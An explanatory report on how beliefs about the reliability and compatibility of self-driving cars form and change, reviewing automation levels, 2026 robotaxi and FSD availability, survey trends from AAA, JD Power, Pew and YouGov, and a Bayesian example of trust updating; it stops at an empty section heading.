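# How beliefs about the reliability and compatibility of self-driving cars change, and how they affect adoption

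## What do reliability, compatibility and willingness to adopt mean for a self-driving car?

A self-driving car can steer, brake and accelerate without a person working the controls. The hardware and software that do this make up an automated driving system (ADS). In the 2020s, companies began selling these systems to car owners and operating taxis that use them. Whether a person uses one depends on its price, the law and where that person lives. It also depends on whether they believe that the system works reliably and that it suits the way they travel. Researchers call the second belief *compatibility*. *Willingness to adopt* is a person's stated readiness to ride in, buy or subscribe to a self-driving system, whether or not they later do so.

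### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a scale that runs from Level 0 (no automation beyond warnings and momentary help) to Level 5. The scale sorts systems by who is responsible for the driving, so a capable system can still have a low level. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. For example, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can follow a route through city streets and stop at traffic lights, but the person in the driver's seat is responsible for everything it does. At Level 3, the person may look away while the system drives in certain conditions, but must take over when the car signals. Mercedes-Benz designed its Drive Pilot to work this way in slow motorway traffic.

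A Level 4 car needs no human supervision within set places and conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, are Level 4 cars that carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only inside a mapped area. A Level 5 car could drive on any road, in any weather, that a competent human driver could manage, but nobody sells or operates one.

The SAE standard reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, but researchers do not always follow it. *How to Promote Autonomous Driving with Evolving Technology* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how carmakers should price these systems, applies the term to Tesla's FSD, which is below Level 3, as well as to Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 product. Loose terminology also causes problems in surveys, because two people who answer a question about "self-driving cars" may be thinking of quite different machines.

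### What people could buy or ride in late 2026

In the United States, private buyers could get several Level 2 systems, including FSD and systems from General Motors and Ford that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. Driverless rides came mainly from Waymo. It served 15 American cities at the end of October and planned to add 15 more, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, Waymo had reported more than 400,000 rides a week nationwide. In September, California alone had 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Uber offered self-driving cars through its app in seven cities by August and expected to offer them in as many as 15 by the end of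 the year, according to *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026).

Tesla runs a smaller robotaxi service in parts of Texas and Florida, and in November it began to offer selected private buyers the Cybercab, a two-seater that normally has no steering wheel or pedals. According to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, the car costs $29,990 before taxes, with a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit and a compulsory subscription at $299 a month. It drives itself only where Tesla's robotaxis already run. Tesla planned the first deliveries for December. Before the Cybercab, the automation had mostly been Level 2 in cars that people own and Level 4 in cars that they hail, but a Cybercab owner would not have to supervise the driving.

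China also has both kinds of product. Li and colleagues name BYD, Li Auto, NIO and Xpeng among the carmakers that sell self-driving software to owners. Baidu, the search company, runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go. In *百度Q3财报*, a news report on Baidu's third-quarter results, 杨 (2026) writes that the service was in 30 cities in October, seemingly including some where it only tests. Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the quarter, and driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from the previous quarter. We can't rank Apollo Go against Waymo from these figures, because Baidu's total is a distance and Waymo's is a number of rides.

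Europe was further behind. By mid-November, 11 countries had given FSD a special permit: Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Slovenia (Herger, 2026, *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries*). About a week later, Italy became the first large EU country to do so, ahead of a European vote due in December, while France still refused (Loupia, 2026, *L’Italie autorise le FSD de Tesla avant le vote européen*). Waymo had planned to start commercial rides in London in September but had no permit by the middle of that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). Its plans for Germany began with mapping streets and running tests with a specialist driver at the wheel (AFP, 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*). Most Europeans who had an opinion of driverless taxis had therefore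 formed it without being able to ride in one at home.

### Actual and perceived reliability

Actual reliability is how often the system fails or crashes over a given distance. Li and colleagues measure it by *disengagements*, moments in road tests when the system meets something it cannot handle and a person has to take over. Companies that test in California report these to the state. They logged 8,216 over 5.1 million kilometres in 2022 and 6,562 over 5.7 million in 2023, so the rate fell 29%, from 1,611 to 1,142 per million kilometres.

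This is a rough measure because cautious test drivers take over sooner than bold ones, companies choose their own routes, and many of the takeovers would not have ended in a crash even if the driver had not taken over. The Californian record also leaves out Level 2 systems such as FSD, so it is at best indirect evidence about the products that most owners could buy. The reliability of those products is even harder to measure because the driver catches many of the system's mistakes, so a low crash count may come from good software, an attentive driver or both. A robotaxi has no driver to correct it, so its crash record comes closer to measuring the system itself.

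Perceived reliability is how dependable a person believes the system to be. People judge this from a friend's story, a crash on the news, the product's name, or how hard the car braked at the last junction, and hardly anyone uses disengagement reports. Perceived reliability can therefore fall even when the software has not changed, or stay the same through years of improvement.

### Trust

Trust involves more than perceived reliability. The most widely used account, John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Both conditions apply when software drives a person through traffic.

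Lee and See trace trust to three kinds of information: what the automation does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Perceived reliability belongs mainly under performance. A person can think a robotaxi drives very well and still distrust it, for instance because they suspect the operator of hiding accidents.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much will use it where it is likely to fail, and those who trust it too little will leave it off when it would be useful. Lee and See also describe the *resolution* of trust, which is how closely it follows differences in capability. An owner who trusts FSD as much in fog as on a dry, empty motorway has poor resolution, even if their trust is about right on average.

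The harm from poorly calibrated trust depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 system is safe only while someone watches it, and a driver who trusts it too much stops watching. A robotaxi passenger does not have to watch the car, so too much trust does not make it drive any worse, though the passenger may accept a risk they would have refused had they known of it. With robotaxis, the more visible harm comes from too little trust, which keeps people from taking rides that would serve them well.

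### Compatibility

An innovation is compatible when a person sees it as consistent with their values, past experience and needs. This definition comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, brought together hundreds of studies of how new things spread. Rogers found that five perceived qualities largely explain how fast people adopt an innovation: its advantage over what they already use, its compatibility, its complexity, how easily they can try it, and how easily they can see the results when others use it.

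In Rogers's best-known illustration, a health worker spent two years in the Peruvian village of Los Molinos trying to persuade about 200 families to boil their drinking water, and persuaded only 11. Boiling kills germs, but by local custom only sick people were supposed to drink hot water. For most of the villagers, the evidence on germs was irrelevant to the decision, so they did not weigh it.

Compatibility is how well a person believes a self-driving car fits their habits, needs, values and wish for control. Someone who likes driving may not want software that does it for them. Compatibility also depends on the product. A person whose eyesight is too poor for a driving licence cannot supervise a Level 2 car, but a robotaxi may suit them better than any other vehicle. Someone who tows a boat every weekend might find a Level 2 car more suitable than a robotaxi. Because compatibility is a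 belief, it can be mistaken, just as perceived reliability can.

### Why the two beliefs do different work

Li and colleagues call compatibility "a prerequisite" for a purchase. They argue that cautious consumers drop out at once if they think the system does not suit how they use a car. Only those who think it suitable then consider whether it is reliable enough. Both beliefs can change later, as people learn what the system does and as the technology improves. Li and colleagues base their two-stage model of purchase on these ideas.

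Suppose that 400 of 1,000 car owners think a system would suit them, and that half of those 400 also think it reliable enough. Then 200 are willing to buy. If a run of good safety news raises that share to three quarters, 300 will be willing. Safety news can't raise the number above 400, because the other 600 ignore it. Reaching them requires changing their view of whether the system is for people like them.

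Li and colleagues assumed this prerequisite in their model, however, and did not test it on consumers. Rogers's scheme is looser because compatibility is only one of five qualities, so a large enough advantage could make up for a poor fit. But Rogers, following the sociologist Edward Hassinger, also held that people seldom attend to messages about an innovation until they feel a need for it, which in practice is close to a prerequisite. The two beliefs also overlap. A driver who says "it isn't for me, I'd be on edge the whole time" is giving a reason about fit that depends on a judgement about reliability. The model's sequence is probably right for many people but too simple for others.

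### Attitude, willingness and use

Several steps separate a favourable opinion of self-driving cars from a paid subscription. Researchers measure these steps in different ways, and each way misses something.

| Step | What the person does | Studies that measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Likes, fears or trusts the technology | Opinion polls and questionnaires | Respondents may picture different levels of automation |
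| Stated willingness | Says that they would ride, buy or subscribe | Surveys, and experiments in which people choose between priced options | Saying yes costs nothing |
| First use | Takes a ride or starts a trial | Field trials, operators' records, surveys about past rides | Early users tend to be keen already |
| Continued use | Rides again, renews or cancels | Ride and subscription records over time, and surveys that return to the same users | Records seldom include reasons |

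Most long-running polls are *repeated cross-sections*, in which the pollster asks a new sample of people the same question each time. These polls are good for tracking the average, but they can't show who changed their mind, and the average may stay flat even when many people change their minds in opposite directions. In a *panel*, researchers question the same people each time, so they can see individual change, although some members drop out and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

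A *selection effect* is a difference between users and non-users that existed before the use and may have caused it. If riders trust robotaxis more than other people do, the ride may have raised their trust, or they may have booked it because they already trusted the car. Operators can add to the problem by limiting who can ride when they first open in a city. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company began letting anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a car on 14 October 2026, after carrying passengers there since earlier in the year. A survey of riders from those first months would have reached people who got access before the general public. Researchers can deal with selection by randomly choosing who gets a ride, or at least by questioning people before and after it.

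### One owner, from first hearing to cancelling

Ruth, a hypothetical Tesla owner, lives ten minutes from her work in Dayton, Ohio. A colleague tells her about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. She likes driving and her trips are short, so she thinks of it as a gadget for other people. Over the next year she hears in passing about a crash and a new safety report, but neither changes what she does. A pollster would record her as unwilling to adopt FSD, and might wrongly attribute that to fear.

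Then her employer moves her to Cincinnati, about an hour away by motorway. The system has not changed, but she now has a use for it, and for the first time she wants to know whether it works. She watches videos, asks the colleague how often he has to take over, and decides that it is probably good enough on a motorway. She would now tell the pollster that she is willing, although she has still never used it.

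She takes a free trial. The car holds its lane well for a week and then brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge. Her estimate of its reliability drops, then recovers over the following days. She now trusts it on the open road but switches it off near roadworks. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has gained resolution. When the trial ends, she subscribes. That winter in Phoenix, she rides in a Waymo and enjoys reading on the way to the airport. The ride is evidence about Waymo's car but fairly weak evidence about her own, which does not let her read while it drives.

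She cancels after five months. She has had no more frights and would call the system reliable if asked. But watching it for an hour tires her about as much as driving does, and she misses driving. An analyst who had only her start and stop dates from Tesla's records might well conclude that she cancelled because of the fright at the bridge.

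## How have people's views moved since 2016?

Since 2019, American drivers' opinion of Level 2 assistance has improved, but on most measures their opinion of cars that need no driver has not. Nearly all the evidence on change is American. The motoring club AAA, its research charity and the market research firm JD Power have each asked new samples of people much the same questions for years. Most polls from other countries are one-offs, which can show how countries differ but not how opinion is changing.

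### AAA's question about fear

Since 2016, AAA has asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, would trust it or are unsure. In the first wave, three in four were afraid, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Reports of the next wave, in January 2017, give either 75% or 78% for the same result. Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) opens with "three-quarters" and later gives 78%. Of the 1,012 adults surveyed, 19% would trust the car and 4% were unsure. Fortune (2017) also reports 78% and says the figure had not changed since 2016, so the first wave's "three in four" may be a rounded 78% too.

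By December 2017, the share of people who were afraid had dropped to 63%. *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reports AAA's estimate that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year earlier. But in April 2018, a few weeks after an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, 73% were afraid, 20% would trust the car and 7% were unsure (Fortune, 2018). In January 2019, 71% of 1,008 adults interviewed by telephone were afraid. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) gives a margin of error of four points. The ten-point rise in early 2018 is too big to be sampling error, but the two-point drop after it could easily be.

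In January 2020, AAA switched to a probability-based panel, a standing pool of people whom a survey firm recruits at random. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warned that the results were "not directly comparable" with earlier ones. AAA's *Self-Driving Cars Stuck in Neutral on the Road to Acceptance* (2020) reported that 12% of people in that wave would trust a self-driving car and 28% did not know how they felt, which leaves about 60% afraid.

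Joining the two halves of the series shows fear falling by 11 points in a year. Trust was also lower, at 12% against 20% in April 2018, and the share who were unsure had quadrupled. "Unsure" was already a possible answer before 2020, but AAA may have made it easier to choose, because telephone interviewers often leave it off the list they read out, while online forms usually show it next to the other answers. AAA may also have changed the wording.

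One way around this problem is to exclude people who are unsure and calculate the share of the rest who are afraid, as the last column of the table does.

| Wave | Afraid | Unsure | Trust | Afraid, as a share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75–78% | – | – | – |
| January 2017 | 78% | 4% | 19% | 80% |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% | 78% |
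| January 2019 | 71% | – | – | – |
| *Method changes* | | | | |
| January 2020 | about 60% | 28% | 12% | 83% |
| 2021 | 54% | 32% | 14% | 79% |
| 2022 | 55% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 68% | about 25% | 9% | 88% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

On this measure, fear did not fall in 2020, and its level in 2025 is about the same as in early 2017. But the measure has its own flaw, because it excludes people who may be truly undecided. If some Americans moved from fear to uncertainty around 2020, AAA's figures can't distinguish them from people who would have said "unsure" all along if they'd had the option.

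Engram's *Would You Get in a Self-Driving Car?* gives the figures for 2021. Views changed little in 2022, and then the share of people who were afraid rose by 13 points in a year, which AASHTO Journal's *AAA* (2023) called a "major increase". CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* gives the shares who were unsure or trusting. The survey method does not explain the rise, because AAA used a probability-based panel in both January 2021 (The Georgia Sun, 2021) and January 2023 (CBT News, 2023).

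The decline in fear since then has been slower. Carey reported that 66% of respondents were afraid in 2024 (*Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future*), and Burnett (2025) reported 61% in 2025, from 1,095 respondents (*AAA poll shows persistent US distrust of autonomous vehicles*). Two samples of about a thousand people can differ by three or four points by chance, so a five-point fall is weak evidence by itself. But trust rose from 9% to 13% over the same year, which makes a real decline in fear more likely. Even so, Puma reported that the share of drivers who wanted carmakers to prioritize self-driving fell from 18% in 2022 to 13% in 2025 (*Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

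AAA does not appear to have published a 2026 survey by early December. Its latest figure therefore predates Waymo's arrival in most of the cities Waymo served by the end of October 2026.

### Level 2 and driverless cars

AAA's fear question groups all fully self-driving cars together and doesn't cover driver assistance. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the club's research charity, asks about each level of automation separately. Every July or August it surveys an online panel that represents the American population, and it lends a device or an internet connection to households that lack one. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, published in April 2026, covers between 1,804 and 2,218 drivers a year, or 13,910 in all.

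Respondents first watch a video that explains the six levels. The researchers then keep only licensed drivers who say they understand at least something about vehicle automation. These steps matter because many Americans misunderstand the names of driver-assistance systems. CBT News reported that in AAA's 2023 survey, 22% thought that a system called Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist could drive a car with no human help. The Foundation's drivers are better informed than the general public, and they are judging roughly the same machines.

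Between 2019 and 2025, the share of these drivers who trusted Level 2 technology to avoid a crash rose, while the share who trusted Levels 4 and 5 fell. The fall was statistically significant among men, and drivers with a bachelor's degree showed a similar pattern. Men and graduates were also more likely to want high levels of automation, so trust fell among the people a seller of driverless cars would expect to buy first.

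The researchers also asked which level of automation drivers would feel safest having in a car they use regularly, but they have data on this only from 2021 onward. Over that period, Level 2 became a more common choice, Level 4 became less common relative to no automation, and the fewest drivers chose Level 5.

Drivers also said which level they would be most comfortable owning within the next couple of years if cost were no barrier. The share who chose Level 2 rose over time, ranging from 20% to 26%. Level 3 stayed at 23% or 24%, and none of the other levels showed a significant trend. So trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell without a measurable drop in the share of drivers who would choose one. Those drivers were probably mostly enthusiasts to begin with, and a question that sets price aside tends to overstate demand.

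Every worry the researchers asked about declined for Level 2 over the period, while worries about Levels 3 to 5 mostly did not change, leaving a wide gap by 2025. The table shows the share of drivers who were very or extremely concerned.

| Concern in 2025 | Level 2 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| Price | 46.8% | 71.7% |
| Hacking | 36.0% | 68.1% |
| Data privacy | 39.6% | 61.4% |

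Malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation, which suggests that perceived reliability remains the main obstacle for drivers who follow the subject at all. For Level 2, only slightly more drivers worried about malfunction than about price. Fewer worried about relying on Level 2 too much (44.0%), losing control (32.6%), distraction (30.1%) or confusion over how to use it (24.9%).

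The Foundation also asked how comfortable respondents were with different vehicles at Level 5 automation, meaning the vehicle could drive itself anywhere at any time. Comfort with a driverless subway or train started highest and rose. It fell for the driver's own car, a rental car, a bus or van, and a ride-hailing car or taxi. The researchers label the last of these "robotaxi", but Waymo's cars can't drive anywhere at any time, so the decline is only indirect evidence about them.

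The result for trains shows that people do not object to all driverless transport. In AAA's 2019 survey, 53% were comfortable with slow people movers like those at airports and theme parks, while 71% were afraid of self-driving cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports the same pattern in London, where most people would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. A train has a track to itself and cannot swerve, and many passengers have already ridden one without a driver.

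It is less clear why views of Level 2 and the higher levels moved in opposite directions. The researchers point out that most newer cars now have the parts of a Level 2 system, so more drivers have encountered it. They also mention news coverage of robotaxis that passed stopped school buses or drove through police scenes. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey can't test either.

### What 316 drivers chose, years apart

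The Foundation's survey is a repeated cross-section, but it draws its sample from a standing panel, so some people answered more than once. They include 316 drivers who named a preferred level in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025.

About 57% of people who first preferred Level 4 or Level 5 later chose a lower level, and about half of those who first preferred Level 0 or Level 1 later chose a higher one. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards moderate automation. The table converts their percentages back into numbers of people and totals how many chose each level the second time.

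| Level | First chose it | Later moved down | Stayed | Later moved up | Chose it the second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | – | 17 | 16 | 38 |
| 1 | 30 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 33 |
| 2 | 76 | 15 | 40 | 21 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 25 | 16 | 65 |
| 4 | 58 | 33 | 19 | 6 | 39 |
| 5 | 49 | 28 | 21 | – | 41 |

Much of this movement could be *regression to the mean*. Suppose a driver's real preference is around Level 3, but their answer varies with their mood or what they last read. If they happen to say Level 5 in 2019, their next answer will probably be lower, even though their view hasn't changed. Similarly, if they happen to say Level 0, their next answer will probably be higher. The scale also limits how answers can change, since someone who chose Level 5 can't go higher and someone who chose Level 0 can't go lower. So if people answer a little randomly, those who first chose an extreme level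 will tend to move toward the middle in later surveys.

If random answers were the only cause, though, the totals would stay about the same, because other people's random answers would refill the ends of the scale. This is what happened at the bottom. Of the drivers who first chose Level 0 or 1, 25 moved to Level 2 or above, but 33 others moved down to Level 0 or 1, so the group grew slightly, from 63 to 71. The finding that about half of these drivers moved up is therefore no evidence that sceptics were becoming more favourable to automation.

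On balance, drivers moved away from driverless cars (Levels 4 and 5) and towards supervised ones (Level 2). Fifty-four drivers moved from Levels 4 and 5 to a lower level and only 27 moved up into them, so that group shrank from 107 to 80. The Level 2 group grew from 76 to 100. Across the whole scale, 111 people moved down and 74 moved up, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. Random answering can explain most of the individual moves, but not the net shift.

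The shift may have causes other than changing views of the technology. These drivers were four to six years older the second time, and drivers aged 60 and over tended to prefer Level 2. The researchers also caution that the 316 drivers do not necessarily represent American drivers as a whole. Still, the net shift is consistent with the much larger yearly samples, in which Level 2 was the only level to gain popularity.

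### Better understanding without more confidence

Between 2024 and 2026, consumers got better at recognizing full automation, but their confidence in self-driving vehicles did not rise. The share who could correctly identify full automation grew from 43% to 58%. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) puts the company's Mobility Confidence Index, which runs from 0 to 100, at 37 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 again in April 2026, when 2,898 vehicle owners took part. The index combines answers on seven subjects, including personal vehicles, public transport, sharing the road with driverless vehicles and willingness to buy one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people fear driverless cars because they misunderstand them.

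JD Power surveys new people each time, so individual views could have moved in opposite directions while the index stayed flat. Some people may have become more confident once they learned what full automation is. Others may have been comfortable with "self-driving" cars because they pictured a driver ready to take over, and become less comfortable when they learned there was none. People can also know what full automation is without knowing how often robotaxis crash.

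People's concerns were mostly about reliability. 60% named personal safety, 58% the handling of emergencies, and 51% performance in bad weather or heavy traffic. But 30% said an automated vehicle would not be valuable to them at any point in their lives, which is a judgement about compatibility. If Li and colleagues are right that compatibility is a prerequisite for buying, better safety figures would do little to persuade this group.

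Among the people who did see some value, between 24% and 28%, depending on the demographic group, said they would most want such a car in retirement. People were also more willing to trust a driverless car with deliveries than with children or other loved ones. In JD Power's survey, 54% had high trust in a driverless car to collect food and 31% to carry children. In AAA's 2019 survey, 44% were comfortable with driverless deliveries and about one in five with sending their loved ones in such a car. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure a trend.

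### Signs of warming in 2026

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable and 16% somewhat comfortable, while 71% said not too or not at all comfortable, including 43% who said not at all. People who had ridden in one were far more comfortable, but they made up only 5% of the sample and may have differed from the others before their first ride.

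Lack of awareness is unlikely to explain the discomfort. The TBD National Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Texas, surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March and found that 81% knew companies were offering self-driving rides.

The clearest sign that Americans have recently become more favorable toward driverless cars comes from three YouGov polls, which asked US citizens how enthusiastic they were about the cars' development. In March 2025, 7% were very enthusiastic and 19% somewhat enthusiastic (YouGov, *Driverless Cars*, 2025). The figures were 7% and 18% in September 2025 (YouGov, *Driverless Cars*, 2025) and 11% and 21% in May 2026 (YouGov, *Driverless Cars*, 2026). The total therefore rose from 25% to 32% in about eight months. Each poll surveyed between 1,100 and 1,200 people, and the first two had margins of error of about four points, so the rise is probably real,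 but only the latest poll shows it.

*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026), a news report from October, says Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, though many aren't ready to give up the wheel completely. It is easier to support the technology's development than to ride in the car. When YouGov asked 1,002 American adults about driverless taxis, 22% said they would trust one a great deal or a fair amount, and 53% said they would reject them under any circumstances. 78% would choose a taxi with a human driver if it cost the same and was just as convenient.

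### Britain and other countries

Britons are even warier than Americans. YouGov (2025) polled 1,000 British adults that October, and 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi in any situation, six points more than in the American poll. If price and convenience were the same, 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver and 6% a driverless one.

In January 2026, YouGov asked a larger sample of 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on the country's roads. Assuming the figures in YouGov (2026) follow the order of the question, 20% were in favour, 62% were against and 18% were undecided. On the same assumption, 23% of the same people were willing to ride in one if the law allowed it and 68% were unwilling, including 43% who were very unwilling.

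By November, YouGov had compared Britain with France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. People in most of the other countries also tended to be uneasy. Singapore was the exception, with 43% positive, according to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In* (2026). That article is a repost of a British motoring magazine's story, so it is a weaker source than YouGov.

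A much larger comparison suggests that nationality explains only a little of how any one person feels about driverless cars. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, who rated how comfortable they would be in a driverless car from 0 to 10. On average across the countries, 57% gave a rating of 3 or less, which the researchers counted as uncomfortable. Americans were more uncomfortable than average. People in Japan and South Korea were more at ease, but the Philippines had the highest share of uncomfortable people. Singapore's result therefore can't be explained by a single Asian pattern.

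Across three questions on AI, one of them about driverless cars, Bautista and colleagues estimated that only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes lay between countries. The rest lay between people in the same country, so a person's country is a poor predictor of their attitude. National averages can still differ considerably. In the kind of model they used, one would expect a share of this size if about two thirds of the countries had between 45% and 68% of people uncomfortable.

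Interviews for this study took place at different times in different countries, from late 2022 to early 2026, so some of the gaps between countries may be due to timing. The study did not include Britain. Neither study covers China, one of the main places where people can hail a robotaxi.

Londoners are less hostile to self-driving cars than Britons as a whole, but most still feel uncomfortable about them. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that they nevertheless tend to expect the cars to be as safe one day as those with human drivers. These views are compatible if the discomfort is about today's cars or about something other than crashes. In an earlier London poll, which YouGov ran in June for the city's government, 42% opposed autonomous passenger vehicles in the capital and 29% supported them. The London Assembly (2026) reported that 29% of the 1,053 respondents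 were likely to use them. The most common concern was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations (48%). Only 17% trusted the companies much with their personal data, a doubt that would remain even if the cars never crashed.

### Where the surveys conflict

The share of people with a favourable view varies more than twofold between surveys taken within about 18 months of each other. The table compares the main questions.

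| Source | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnett, on AAA | Early 2025, 1,095 in the US | Afraid to ride, would trust it, or unsure? | 13% | 61% |
| Bishop, for Pew | February 2026, 5,119 US adults | How comfortable would you be riding in one? | 23% | 71% |
| YouGov | May 2026, 1,112 US citizens | How enthusiastic are you about their development? | 32% | 61% |
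| YouGov | January 2026, 5,168 British adults | How willing would you be to ride in one? | 23% | 68% |
| London Assembly | June 2026, 1,053 Londoners | How likely would you be to use one? | 29% | – |

Much of the spread among the American polls comes from their wording. AAA offers an answer that lets people avoid taking a side, which about a quarter choose, and its positive answer requires outright trust. Pew separates people who are "somewhat comfortable" from those who are more comfortable, and the two groups combined are ten points larger than AAA's positive share. YouGov's question about enthusiasm doesn't ask people to imagine riding in the car, and it gets the most favourable answers. The unfavourable shares differ less, and a clear majority of Americans is negative on all three questions.

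AAA and the Foundation both found that Americans became warier of self-driving cars over the years to 2025. AAA's fear figure was seven points higher in 2025 than in 2021, and the Foundation found that trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. AAA's figure did fall between 2023 and 2025, which seems to conflict with the Foundation's trend, but timing explains most of the difference. The Foundation's researchers tested for a steady trend across seven years, and such a test can miss a partial recovery at the end.

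JD Power's flat index is harder to reconcile with YouGov's rise in enthusiasm, because their latest waves were only weeks apart. JD Power compared 2026 with 2024, while YouGov's first wave was in March 2025. If opinion dipped in 2025 and then recovered, both could be right. JD Power also surveys only vehicle owners, while YouGov's sample includes people without a car, who may have more use for a robotaxi. And because JD Power's index averages seven subjects, it will hardly move if people warm to only one of them.

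In Britain, two polls taken a day apart reached different conclusions. YouGov's large poll on 29 January 2026 found 68% unwilling to ride in a driverless car. The next day, The Harris Poll UK surveyed 1,000 adults and titled its findings *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* (2026). The difference doesn't show a change in opinion, because the polls asked different questions. The Harris Poll asked about taxis, which people can try once and stop using. YouGov asked about cars with "no human driver on board", straight after asking whether they should be legal.

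## How does a person revise a belief about reliability?

A person starts with an impression of how reliable a self-driving car is, takes a trip, compares the trip with what they expected, adjusts the impression and decides whether to use the car again. Lee and See described trust in automation as a loop of this kind. The loop is easiest to follow with numbers, although hardly anyone does the calculation consciously.

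### The first impression

People have an opinion of self-driving systems before they use one. Ferronato (2022), in *The Perception of Benefits and Risks as External Variables of Situational Trust*, calls this *initial learned trust*. The term comes from Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, who distinguish it from the trust people gain by using a system and from a general tendency to trust machines. Much of it comes from experience with similar technology. In Ferronato's study, trust in autonomous vehicles was related to cruise control use, but this could be because people who already trust automation are more likely to use cruise control.

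Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 1,457 young adults about a wider range of possible influences and trained a model that predicted each person's level of trust from the answers with 85.8% accuracy. The best predictors included the risks and benefits people saw in the cars, their trust in institutions, their earlier experience and their understanding of how the cars work. Personality, culture and driving style mattered less than earlier studies had suggested. Since the researchers questioned people only once, they can't tell whether seeing fewer risks leads people to trust the cars or trusting the cars leads people to see fewer risks.

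### A worked example

Suppose a driver starts commuting with a Level 2 system and counts a trip as a failure if they have to step in. They expect to step in on 2% of trips, based on friends' stories and years of using cruise control. They are about as confident in this estimate as if they had already watched 100 trips and seen two failures.

The first 50 trips, five weeks of commuting, go well. The tally is now 2 failures in 150 trips, so the driver expects a failure on 1.3% of trips. Then the car drifts out of its lane and the driver has to grab the wheel. The tally becomes 3 in 151, which raises the expected failure rate to 2.0%, about what it was before the five weeks of good trips.

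This is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, applied to an outcome that is either a success or a failure. The full result is a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each possible failure rate is and narrows as evidence builds up. The percentages above are its averages. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), a survey of trust models, also interprets the starting belief, or *prior*, as successes and failures that a person expects before any experience.

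How far the estimate moves depends on how firmly the driver holds the prior. The drivers in this table all start at 2%.

| Prior | After 50 clean trips | After a failure on trip 51 | If trip 1 is the failure instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (0.2 failures in 10 trips) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| Medium (2 in 100) | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Firm (20 in 1,000) | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

All three drivers would give a pollster the same opinion at the start, but a failure on the first trip would probably put off only the one with the loose prior. The order of the trips doesn't affect the final tally. With the medium prior, one failure and 50 clean trips bring the tally to 3 in 151 whether the failure comes first or last.

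The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, but carmakers update their software. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) describes models that handle such changes by "forgetting" old ratings, giving recent ones more weight. If the driver halves the weight of earlier evidence after an update, 3 in 151 becomes 1.5 in 75.5. The estimate is still 2.0%, but another 50 clean trips would lower it to 1.2% instead of 1.5%. Discounting earlier evidence is reasonable after a major update but hard to justify if nothing has changed.

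### Why a failure counts for more than a success

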